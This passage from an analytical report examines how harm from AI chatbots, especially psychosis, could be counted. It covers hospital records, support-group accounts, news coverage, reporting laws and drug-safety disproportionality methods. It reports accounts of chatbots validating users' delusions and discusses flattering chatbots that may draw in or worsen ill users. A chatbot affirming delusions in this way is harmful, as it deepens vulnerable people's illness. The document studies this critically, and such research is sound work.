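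OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week doesn't support the Vanderbilt figure either, although Bergson and colleagues say the Vanderbilt figure "converges" with it. OpenAI's estimate includes users with possible signs of illness whatever the cause, while Vanderbilt's figure covers more than three years and includes only patients whose notes link a worsening of their condition to a chatbot.

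The Aarhus study is a closer match. Its 11 patients with delusions were 0.020% of everyone the service saw. Two hospital systems on different continents therefore found documented cases in roughly one or two of every 10,000 psychiatric patients. Both counts depend on what staff happened to write down, so the agreement may reflect similar note-taking as much as similar rates of harm.

Surveys of clinicians don't rely on clinical notes, but they do rely on memory and on who chooses to respond. In January and February 2026, the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated cases in which AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms. Of the 93 who answered, 31 said yes. But the published summary describes the same 31 as having encountered someone who uses AI for mental health purposes, either directly or through a close colleague, so it isn't clear what they said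 yes to. Such use is far more common and mostly harmless. In an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, covered in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, as many as 77% said that their patients use AI.

Even on the stricter reading, the finding that a third of clinicians had met such a case does not give a rate among patients, because a psychiatrist who has seen one case in 2,000 patients counts the same as one who has seen ten in 200. The members' opinions are easier to interpret. Of 94 members, 58 called "AI psychosis" a misleading term for a real concern, and eight thought the matter overblown.

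Bergson and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask about AI use, and that future studies follow patients forward in time with their chat logs. To help with causation, clinicians would have to ask every patient, including those whose crisis seems unrelated to a chatbot. They would also need to record separately when heavy use began and when family or friends first noticed something wrong. In most of the records searched so far, the only firm date is the day the patient reached a doctor.

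## Collections of reported harm

Hospital records leave out people who never reached a hospital. Drug regulators also invite anyone who suspects that a medicine did harm to report it, and then look for patterns across the reports. Chatbots have no comparable system, only a support group's web form, news coverage, some consumer complaints, and a few new laws about what companies must publish.

### How reporting works for medicines

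A spontaneous report is a voluntary report that someone suffered harm after using a product, made without any systematic count of users. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long kept such reports in a database called FAERS. It moved them to a new system, AEMS, on 11 March 2026, according to its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) collects them through its Yellow Card scheme. The World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, pools reports from national centres and held 44 million from 160 countries in January 2026, according to *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026).

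American doctors and patients can report voluntarily to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which must forward any report it receives, as De explains in *FDA Drug Topics*. Consumers, including patients, file 53% of FAERS reports, physicians 25% and lawyers 2.5%, according to Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*. These figures exclude reports on COVID-19 vaccines and reports that don't identify a type of reporter. In Britain, patients can also report directly, and the MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme* tells them that they need only a suspicion, not proof of causality.

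Under the international standard, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), a valid report needs only four things: a harmful event, a suspected medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. A patient can be identifiable without being named. MHRA's *What to include in your Yellow Card of an adverse drug reaction* accepts the patient's age or sex, and lets a doctor add a code that identifies the patient to the doctor but not to the regulator. The form also has optional questions that bear on cause, such as dates of treatment, other drugs taken in the previous three months, medical history and what happened if the patient took the drug again. A report can therefore count towards a pattern while containing almost nothing that would help to judge whether the medicine caused the harm.

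Staff then translate the reporter's words into standard terms from MedDRA, a medical dictionary. "I thought the newsreader was talking about me" might become "delusion of reference". This makes millions of reports searchable, but anyone looking for psychosis has to decide which terms to include. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 24,537 different terms in use across four databases.

The same case is often reported more than once. A patient and a doctor may both report it, or a follow-up may not be linked to the original report. VigiBase uses software that compares pairs of reports sharing at least one drug and a broad category of harm. It adds points for matching details and subtracts points for mismatches. A match on a rare drug adds more points than a match on paracetamol, because two unrelated patients are unlikely to share a rare drug by chance. When Barrett and colleagues tested the latest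 version on drug reports, 54% of the pairs it flagged were true duplicates, and it found between 40% and 86% of the known duplicates, depending on the test set. Panajotovikj and Mestres ran their own matching procedure on 26.3 million FAERS reports and had 20.3 million left.

Finally, people read the results. At the MHRA, physicians, pharmacists and scientists assess Yellow Cards together, without giving a verdict on each one. They look for a signal, a pattern in reports that justifies further study but doesn't prove cause.

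### Why a pile of reports is not a rate

Most harm goes unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that put under-reporting as high as 94%. It also describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Only 4% of the 674 episodes over six years reached the national reporting programme. Doctors can hardly miss this condition, and drugs are its best-known cause, so there is little reason to expect better reporting of a psychosis that might have many causes.

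Publicity changes how much harm goes unreported, which makes counts of reports hard to compare over time. Suppose a product harms 1,000 people a year and 5% of them report it, which gives 50 reports. If 10% report it after a television documentary, the count doubles to 100 although the product is no more dangerous. Regulators call this stimulated reporting. The international guideline lists media coverage and litigation among its triggers but instructs companies to treat the resulting reports as spontaneous. People may also report more about a recently launched drug than about one that doctors have known for decades. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* concludes that nobody can separate the contributions of these influences to the number of reports.

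Chatbots have been both new and heavily publicised, so any collection of reports about them would have these problems at close to their worst.

The third fault is that a reporting system does not record how many people use a product. A hundred reports could come from a product with a thousand users or a hundred million. De therefore warns in a set of slides that reports cannot establish how often a harm occurs. Statistical tests that compare the mix of harms reported for different products partly avoid this problem, but they don't supply the number of users.

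Reporting systems have still proved useful, mostly for harms that are distinctive or rare in people who don't take the drug. A few dozen cases of skin loss after a new antibiotic would be alarming at almost any level of use. Psychosis is much harder to assess this way, because about 319,000 ChatGPT users would have a first episode each year even if chatbots caused none. If 5% of those episodes led to a report, regulators would receive about 16,000 sincere and technically valid reports a year.

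### The Human Line Project's 185 accounts

The closest thing to a reporting system for chatbots is a form on the website of the Human Line Project, a Montreal support group for people who believe that AI harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the responses submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. The Human Line Project removed names and contact details before passing the responses to King's College London. The researchers discarded duplicates and responses with too little detail, which left 95 accounts by users and 90 by relatives, partners, friends and others.

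Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each account. They found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts, more often grandiose than persecutory, and 50 of those 102 accounts described a chatbot validating the person's beliefs. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 68% of accounts. Thirty-nine people had gone into hospital and 31 had lost a job. Four relatives or friends described a death by suicide.

Coding a delusion from a few paragraphs is difficult. The two raters agreed on 70.8% of accounts, compared with about 39% expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Morrin and colleagues call this agreement moderate and suggest that the accounts often didn't mention how firmly the person held a belief or whether they had ever tested it.

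The users' accounts differ so much from those of relatives and friends that the combined percentages are of little use.

| Coded as present | Users' own accounts (95) | Accounts by others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 17% | 46% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% (not asked) |
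| First presentation of a new mental illness | 32% | 59% |

Some of these gaps probably reflect the illness, since a spouse will describe a delusion as one when the person in the middle of it usually doesn't. Relatives may also write mainly about the most severe or conspicuous cases, as Morrin and colleagues point out.

The form's wording may also have influenced the answers. The version for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves and whether they had said that the AI was conscious, alive or a real person, which encourages people to answer yes. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the 102 accounts with delusions, but this finding is less interesting if the form suggested it than if people raised it unprompted.

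That version of the form did not ask about previous diagnoses. The overall figure, that 32.4% of the 185 had a previous mental illness, therefore combines the users' own accounts, 55% of which reported one, with accounts whose writers had little reason to mention one. The missing question may also have inflated the number of apparently new illnesses, because an account that leaves out ten years of bipolar disorder reads like a first episode. The raters suspected a new illness in 83 of the 185 accounts, but their agreement on this item was low (kappa 0.35). That count is the most relevant figure for judging whether chatbots make well people ill, but it is one of the least reliable in the dataset.

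We also can't infer from the 50 in 102 how often chatbots validate delusions, because the raters worked from the accounts, without the chat logs. Relatives may never have seen the conversations, and people who had come to blame a chatbot may remember its flattery better than its caution. The true proportion could be higher or lower.

Morrin and colleagues describe the work as preliminary signal detection and decline to draw conclusions about prevalence or cause. Two of them have received research funding from OpenAI for other projects, and the Human Line Project's chief executive is a co-author. The accounts are useful as a signal because they show that people outside hospitals describe grandiose delusions much like those in psychiatrists' published reports, often with serious consequences. They can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, partly because the form for relatives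 included a question about when the harm happened but not about when the chatbot use began. Outside researchers can request the coded data, subject to conditions, but the accounts remain private.

### What reaches the news

News coverage is much more selective about cases than a support group is. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, covering 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 were about a death by suicide and 12 about a psychiatric admission. The Human Line Project's accounts show almost the reverse pattern, with 39 admissions and four suicides.

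The selection is even clearer when the cases are split by age. Minors were the subject of 30% of the articles, compared with 7% of the Human Line Project's accounts. Among articles that recorded both age and severity, 19 of 21 about minors concerned a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. This difference is more likely to reflect which cases make the news than chatbots being especially lethal for teenagers. A sixteen-year-old who becomes psychotic and recovers probably seldom makes the news, because the family has good reason to keep it private. Families who have lost a child may sue, and a lawsuit gives journalists named people and chat transcripts to report on. Of the 45 articles for which the reviewers recorded whether there was legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit.

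These are percentages of articles, although the paper's abstract describes some of them as percentages of cases. A death covered by fifteen outlets counts fifteen times. The search terms may also have biased the sample, because the extra searches included "character AI suicide" but no matching search for psychosis on Character.AI, a platform where users chat with invented characters. All ten articles about that platform concerned minors, and eight were about suicides.

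The articles contain little information for judging whether chatbots caused the harm. Only four of the 71 mentioned an alternative explanation, and more than half did not report whether the person had a psychiatric history. Of the 61 articles coded for evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs and just one on police or medical records. Hudon rightly uses the collection to study how journalists portray harm.

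Incident databases that draw on news also contain only the cases that the press chose to report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor that automatically labels and summarises press coverage. One entry, *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Linked to Harm and Lawsuits*, combines several lawsuits and an unstated number of users into a single incident, so counting such entries would count news stories rather than individual cases. The entry has fields for the industry and the type of harm, but none for a patient's age, the model version or the date of onset. Its AI-generated explanation relies on the lawsuits' allegations to conclude that chatbots "directly caused significant harm".

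The US Federal Trade Commission takes complaints about fraud and unfair business practices directly from consumers. In 2025 the magazine WIRED obtained 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT. Most were ordinary grievances, such as trouble cancelling a subscription, but several described delusions or paranoia. The complaint form has no medical questions, and nobody checks the complaints against clinical records.

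### What companies must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed that October, contains the most specific American reporting duty. It covers "companion chatbots", defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT arguably fits, because the exemption for work tools applies only to bots used solely for purposes such as customer service or productivity. From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

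The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. One user who receives thirty referrals adds thirty to the count, and a company that improves its detection will appear to have more users in crisis. The law limits the report to listed items, which don't include the number of users, so the report can't be used to calculate a rate. The items don't cover psychosis or mania either.

Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Washington requires operators to publish their yearly number of crisis referrals on their websites and apps (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*). Both states require operators to post their yearly reports on suicide protocols online (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate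 AI Companions*, 2026). By the middle of 2026, about a dozen states had some law on companion chatbots, according to MultiState's count in *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*.

Much of FAERS consists of reports that federal law requires makers of FDA-regulated products to forward. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a medicine or a medical device, so this law does not require it to forward a psychiatrist's letter about a patient.

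The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, under two articles. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices, but usually not general-purpose chatbots. Article 55 is more relevant because it covers the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A psychosis that ended in death could qualify, but only if the model directly or indirectly led to it, and the company is the first to judge whether it did. A drug company can't withhold a patient's report because it doubts that the drug caused the harm, and this difference probably matters more than any deadline in the Act.

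None of these laws would give researchers open data on individual cases. California bans identifiers and personal information from its reports, Washington requires only a total, and the EU's reports go to the authorities. The FDA, by contrast, now publishes individual reports on medicines in real time, with identifying details removed.

### What a chatbot report should contain

The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* proposes that name for what such a system would collect: negative mental or behavioural outcomes that follow interaction with digital technology, whether or not the technology caused them. The definition borrows from drug safety, where an adverse event need not be caused by the drug. The proposal covers outcomes ranging from psychosis to social withdrawal and overreliance on a chatbot's answers. A system that collected all of these would fill up with common complaints, so it would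 make sense to begin with psychosis, mania and suicide attempts.

The Yellow Card is a good starting point for the form, with fields that answer the questions left open by the case reports.

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Product, model and any change of model during the period | One product name can cover models that behave very differently |
| Dates and hours of use | First use, start of heavy use, and daily hours over three months, taken from the log if possible | Gives the dose and the order of events |
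| Memory setting | On or off, and when it changed | Lets researchers compare crises with memory on and off |
| First symptom | Date, and who noticed it | Shows whether the illness or the heavy use came first |
| Sleep | Hours per night before and after heavy use began | Shows whether sleep was already failing before the heavy use |
| Drugs | Prescribed drugs, recreational drugs and caffeine, with starts and stops | Several published cases have a rival explanation here |
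| Psychiatric history | Personal and family history, with "none" and "not known" as separate answers | A blank would otherwise pass for good health |
| Consent to share logs | Everything, times of use only, or nothing | Memory is a poor substitute for the record |

The Human Line Project's experience suggests asking users and relatives the same questions. Two more fields would be easy to add. One would ask what prompted the report, since answers such as "I saw a news story" or "my lawyer suggested it" would give a rough measure of stimulated reporting. The other would be a case code, so that a death that appears in a lawsuit, a hospital review and a relative's report is counted only once. Even a perfect form would need a count of users by model version and hours of use, which only the companies have.

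The serious objection is privacy. Months of confiding in a chatbot can leave a record of someone's sexual history, crimes and medical details, along with the secrets of other people who never agreed to share them. Removing the user's name doesn't help much if the log mentions a small town and an unusual job. A patient who is still psychotic may not be able to consent, and asking someone with a delusion about surveillance to hand over their private messages could itself do harm.

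Much of the useful information is in the message times, which show when heavy use began and whether the person was awake at four in the morning. A company could export these without the conversation. Replacing dates with intervals, such as "heavy use began 23 days before the first symptom", would preserve the order of events but hide the actual dates. Where researchers need the text, a hospital or public agency could hold it and let them analyse it there without taking copies. Whoever reports a case could keep the only key linking its code to the patient's name, as doctors already do with Yellow Cards. Patients could decide after they recover whether to share their logs, and could later change their minds.

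These safeguards can bias the sample, because people who agree to share their logs may differ from those who refuse. Perhaps they are angrier with the company or less ashamed of what they wrote. The form should therefore let people submit a report without a log and record the refusal, so that researchers can at least compare the two groups' other answers.

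## Disproportionality analysis of reports

Regulators often receive reports about a medicine without knowing how many people take it. Disproportionality analysis therefore tests whether one kind of harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about others. If 30% of the reports about one chatbot described delusions, against 10% for other chatbots, an analyst would want to know why, even without knowing how many people used each one.

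### From a table to a ratio

The analyst sorts the reports into a two-by-two table. The numbers below are invented, and "version A" is one version of a chatbot.

| | Delusion reports | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | a = 60 | b = 140 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | c = 90 | d = 810 | 900 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

$$PRR = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{60/200}{90/900} = 3.0$$

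The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. Version A has 60 delusion reports to 140 others, and the other chatbots have 90 to 810:

$$ROR = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{60 \times 810}{140 \times 90} \approx 3.9$$

The two ratios are calculated from the same reports and are nearly equal when the harm makes up a small share of them, because b is then almost as large as a + b. The ratios differ here because delusions make up 30% of version A's reports.

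Chance affects all four counts. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of a count is roughly one divided by the count, so the analyst adds up four such fractions to get the uncertainty of the whole ratio. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of drugs and muscle breakdown, builds the usual 95% confidence interval from the square root of that sum, the standard error (SE):

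$$SE = \sqrt{1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d}, \qquad \text{lower limit} = ROR \times e^{-1.96\,SE}, \qquad \text{upper limit} = ROR \times e^{1.96\,SE}$$

For version A, the standard error is about 0.19 and the interval runs from 2.7 to 5.6. With a tenth as many reports in every cell, the ratio would still be 3.9, but the interval would run from 1.2 to 12.5.

The best-known screening thresholds come from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001), which required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the table departs from chance) of at least 4. Version A passes easily, with a chi-squared of about 54. For the ROR, analysts usually require at least three or five reports and a lower confidence limit above 1.

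These thresholds are low, and a large database allows so many comparisons that some will probably meet them by chance. Testing 20 chatbots against 50 kinds of harm would take 1,000 comparisons, and about 25 lower limits would exceed 1 even if no chatbot differed from the rest. The muscle-breakdown study therefore required more than 100 reports per drug and a p value corrected for the number of tests.

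Evans and colleagues applied their thresholds to Britain's Yellow Card reports on 15 new drugs and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known reactions, so the method can presumably find unknown ones too. Another 13% probably came from the disease being treated, and 17% needed further evaluation. For a chatbot, the counterpart of the 13% would be signals from people who were already becoming psychotic when they started using it heavily.

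If a television documentary about version A prompts 100 more people to report delusions they would otherwise have kept to themselves, version A will have 160 delusion reports out of 300. Its PRR will rise from 3.0 to 5.3 and its ROR from 3.9 to 10.3, with a new confidence interval for the ROR of 7.5 to 14.1 that doesn't overlap the old one. Both ratios will rise although nobody's risk has changed, and the confidence interval won't account for this because it allows for chance but not for what prompted people to report.

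*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) suggests recalculating the ratio over time to see whether it jumped after a warning or a news story. This would show the documentary's effect if there were enough reports from before it. Chatbots have been in the news for so long, however, that an earlier period without coverage may be hard to find.

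### When there are only a few reports

A ratio based on one or two reports can be very large by chance. To deal with this, Bayesian versions of the method assume at first that the product is unremarkable and move away from that assumption only as reports accumulate. Statisticians call the resulting pull towards the ratio expected of an unremarkable product shrinkage.

These versions compare the observed number of reports, O, with the number expected, E, if the harm took up the same share of every product's reports. For version A,

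$$E = \frac{(a+b)(a+c)}{a+b+c+d} = \frac{200 \times 150}{1{,}100} \approx 27.3$$

against 60 observed. The information component, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses to screen the World Health Organization's database, is

$$IC = \log_2 \frac{O + 0.5}{E + 0.5}$$

A value of 0 means that there are as many reports as expected, and each additional point doubles the ratio of observed to expected reports. Analysts look for a 95% interval whose lower limit is above 0. Version A has a value of 1.1.

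Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts shrinks a high ratio more when the counts are small. If one report came in where 0.1 were expected, the raw ratio would be 10 and the adjusted ratio 2.5. If 100 reports came in where 10 were expected, the raw ratio would again be 10, but the adjusted ratio would be 9.6.

The empirical Bayes geometric mean estimates the amount of shrinkage from the database. The method measures how widely the observed-to-expected ratios vary across all pairs of product and harm, then pulls each ratio towards the typical value, most strongly where there are few reports. The result for each pair is an average of the ratios that remain plausible for it. Cutroneo and colleagues give the usual threshold as a lower 90% limit of at least 2.

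Liraglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, shows how unstable the unshrunk figures can be. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* found an ROR of 18.1 for completed suicide in the FDA's reports (95% interval 7.0 to 47.2), from a very small number of cases. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* (Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues, 2024) found an ROR of 0.18 for the same drug and harm in the World Health Organization's database, from 19 reports. The estimates differ by a factor of 100 and their intervals are far from overlapping, so small numbers can't fully explain the difference. The two analyses drew on different reports, and an ROR also depends heavily on which harms are reported for the other drugs.

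### Choosing what to compare a chatbot with

Comparing version A with other companies' chatbots tests whether it differs from them. If every chatbot triggered psychosis equally often, the ratio would be 1 for all of them, however many people they harmed.

Comparing a chatbot with the same company's earlier versions tests whether an update made things worse. The users are likely to be more alike than those of two different companies. But a new version may attract more reports because it is new or because the press began covering the subject between releases.

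Comparing chatbots with other apps, such as social media or games, would come closest to testing whether chatbots in general are linked to delusions, but it would also introduce the largest differences in reporting. A mother who has read about "AI psychosis" may report her son's chatbot but might not think to report the video game he played on the same nights. Some of those other apps may also attract or harm vulnerable people, which would make chatbots look safer than they are.

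Studies of semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, show how much the choice of comparison drugs matters. Schoretsanitis and colleagues compared reports of suicidal ideation for semaglutide with those for all other drugs, then with those for three drugs used for the same conditions. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation* used the European database to compare reports of suicidal events among drugs in semaglutide's class.

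| Semaglutide compared with | Database | ROR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All other drugs | World Health Organization | 1.45 (1.18–1.77) |
| Metformin (diabetes) | World Health Organization | 3.86 (2.91–5.12) |
| Orlistat (weight loss) | World Health Organization | 4.24 (2.69–6.69) |
| Dapagliflozin (diabetes) | World Health Organization | 5.56 (3.23–9.60) |
| Dulaglutide (same class) | European | 2.05 (1.40–3.01) |
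| Liraglutide (same class) | European | 0.51 (0.38–0.69) |

Someone who wanted to alarm the public could choose the comparison that gives 5.56, and the manufacturer could choose the one that gives 0.51. Comparing with "all other drugs" gives a modest figure partly because that group includes psychiatric medicines, which are often prescribed to people who are already suicidal. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the whole database and then adding narrower comparisons, each chosen in advance to address a particular bias. Chatbots have no such database, so whoever collects the reports will also decide what to compare them with.

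A product can also account for so many of the reports that it hides its own signal, which is called masking. Suppose 600 of the 900 comparison reports in the invented example were about earlier versions of the same chatbot, and 30% of those described delusions. The other 300 were about other companies' chatbots, and 10% of those described delusions. Version A's PRR would be 3.0 against the other companies' chatbots but only 1.3 against all 900 reports, which is below the threshold. An analyst could detect the masking by removing the reports about earlier versions and recalculating the PRR.

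Masking is worse in the Bayesian versions because the expected count includes the product's own reports. Even if every delusion report in a database concerned one product, that product's observed-to-expected ratio could not exceed 1 divided by its share of all reports. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 68% of the Human Line Project's accounts. If ChatGPT had that share of a database's reports, its ratio could not exceed about 1.47, so it could not reach the empirical Bayes threshold of 2 however dangerous it was.

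Publicity about another harm can also hide a signal for psychosis. Hudon found that news coverage of chatbots focuses heavily on suicide. If that coverage prompted 400 extra reports of self-harm for version A and none of delusions, delusions would fall from 30% to 10% of that version's reports and the PRR would drop to 1.0, so the signal would disappear.

### Why no ratio of reports is a risk

In the invented table, delusions account for three times as large a share of reports about version A as of reports about the other chatbots, but this does not mean that version A's users have three times the risk. If version A had 20 million users and the other chatbots had 10 million in total, there would be 3 delusion reports per million users for version A and 9 per million for the others, even though version A's PRR is 3.0.

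A little algebra shows what the ROR does measure. Let $r$ be the share of a product's users who develop delusions, and $s$ the share who suffer some other reportable harm. Let $q$ be the share of the delusions that someone reports, and $p$ the share of the other harms. With $N$ users, version A gets $N r_A q_A$ delusion reports and $N s_A p_A$ others. Dividing one by the other removes $N$, which is why the method works without a user count. Writing $O$ for the other chatbots,

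$$ROR = \frac{r_A}{r_O} \times \frac{s_O}{s_A} \times \frac{q_A/p_A}{q_O/p_O}$$

Only the ratio $r_A/r_O$ compares risks of delusion. The ROR equals this ratio if other harms are equally common with both products and publicity has increased reporting of delusions, relative to other harms, equally for both, or if the errors cancel. If a company halved version A's other harms, version A's ROR would rise from 3.9 to 7.7, although users would be no more likely to become delusional.

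Even a perfect estimate of $r_A/r_O$ would not show that version A caused anything. It compares people who use version A with people who use something else, and illness can influence that choice. Someone with a forming delusion might drop a chatbot that argues and settle on one that agrees. The agreeable chatbot would then receive more delusion reports even if its flattery did no harm. If the flattery did do harm, both effects would add to the reports. The table doesn't record how users were doing before their first message, so it can't show whether the chatbot triggered their illness or the illness drew them to the chatbot.

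Drug safety researchers call the medical form of this problem confounding by indication. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of pancreatitis in people taking diabetes drugs, who are already at higher risk because of their diabetes. They also report that comparisons of these ratios with relative risks from epidemiological studies have found weak to moderate correlations at best, and only for some kinds of reaction. For harms that are common even without the drug, they recommend using healthcare records instead.

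Researchers have often ignored these limits. A review of 100 randomly chosen disproportionality analyses, cited by Cutroneo and colleagues, found that many overstated causal links or gave clinical advice that their data could not support. READUS-PV, a guideline for reporting such analyses, is meant to curb this. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes how 34 experts agreed on its checklist of 14 items, plus four for the abstract. The checklist covers how to report an analysis, not how to do one. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, a commentary, calls the guideline's value in reducing false positives speculative until someone tests it. Schoretsanitis and colleagues followed the guideline and still concluded that semaglutide's ROR of 1.45 "warrants urgent clarification", a reasonable request that was later met.

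### What became of three psychiatric signals

Varenicline, sold as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. Its American label gained a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, in 2009 after reports of suicidal thoughts and of aggressive and erratic behaviour, according to Psychiatric News' *Industry Briefs*. In *Suicidal Behavior and Depression in Smoking Cessation Treatments*, Moore, Furberg and colleagues (2011) examined 9,575 serious American reports on varenicline and found that the odds of a report describing depression or suicidal behaviour were 8.4 times those for nicotine replacement.

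Reports about smokers trying to quit are a poor basis for judging a drug's psychiatric effects, since nicotine withdrawal affects mood and smokers may already be at higher risk of suicide. The FDA required the manufacturers to run a trial called EAGLES. *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch* (Anthenelli, Benowitz and West, 2016) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, another drug called bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. About half of the smokers had a psychiatric history.

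| Moderate or severe psychiatric events | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric history | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Psychiatric history | 6.5% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

The trial's comparison of varenicline with the patch is the closest to the comparison that gave 8.4. People on varenicline had about half as many events as people on the patch among those with no psychiatric history, and about a quarter more among those with one. The trial counted a wider range of psychiatric events than Moore and colleagues did, but that can hardly explain such a large gap between its results and 8.4.

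The trial's results are only partly reassuring for people with a psychiatric history. Varenicline's excess over placebo in that group was 1.6 percentage points, with an interval from slightly below zero to 3.6, which is compatible with either no effect or a real one. The participants were also stable, and the trial excluded people at risk of suicide, as The Hospitalist noted. It also reported that ten of the FDA's 19 advisers voted to remove the boxed warning, four to modify it and five to keep it.

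In December 2016 the FDA removed the boxed warning (Pfizer, *FDA Approves Removal Of Boxed Warning Regarding Serious Neuropsychiatric Events*, 2016). The FDA (2016) described the risk as "lower than previously suspected" but still present, especially in people being treated for mental illness. The reports had greatly exaggerated the danger to most users, but may have partly reflected a real risk to vulnerable users.

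In July 2023 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began reviewing the GLP-1 receptor agonists semaglutide and liraglutide after Iceland's regulator passed on reports of suicidal thoughts. EMA said then that it was not yet clear whether the medicines or the patients' underlying conditions were responsible, according to The Pharmacist. By April 2024 its safety committee had concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024).

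The FDA took longer and gathered more evidence. It pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or in psychosis. It also followed 2.2 million people with type 2 diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or another class of drug, and found no increase in intentional self-harm. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from the three weight-loss products that carried it.

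Other cohort studies suggest that the signal arose because GLP-1 drugs went to people who were already at higher risk. *Neuropsychiatric Safety of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and Tirzepatide* (Jani, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a British study in which people on GLP-1 drugs had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour than people on two other classes of diabetes drug. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients, the relative risks fell to 1.02 and 0.91.

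But the trials often excluded people with major psychiatric illness, and Jani and colleagues want monitoring to continue for such patients. Schoretsanitis and colleagues had found a much higher ROR, 4.45, among reports that also mentioned antidepressants. The trials provide little evidence about that group.

Later studies support some psychiatric signals. In the early 2000s, neurologists described patients with Parkinson's disease who had begun to gamble compulsively after starting dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the brain chemical dopamine. In the DOMINION study of 3,090 Parkinson's patients, Weintraub and colleagues (2010) found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in 17.1% of those taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% of the rest, an odds ratio of 2.7. Doctors now warn patients about this risk.

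Moore, Glenmullen and Mattison analysed the FDA's reports of such behaviour in 2014 and found a PRR of 278 for these drugs. The harm was real, but the PRR was about a hundred times the odds ratio among patients. Reports about other drugs almost never mention gambling, so a few hundred reports about these drugs were enough to produce a very large ratio. It is also hard to miss when a retired teacher with Parkinson's suddenly empties a savings account at a casino, and the compulsion often fades when the drug is reduced or stopped. Such a case is much more distinctive than a first psychosis at 22.

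### Chatbot reports so far

Nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of chatbot reports. The calculations would be quick, but there is no shared collection in which people report all kinds of harm from many chatbots in standard terms. Researchers could use the Human Line Project's 185 accounts to build a small table of delusions and other harms reported for ChatGPT and for other chatbots, but it would mostly reflect who turns to a support group for people harmed by AI.

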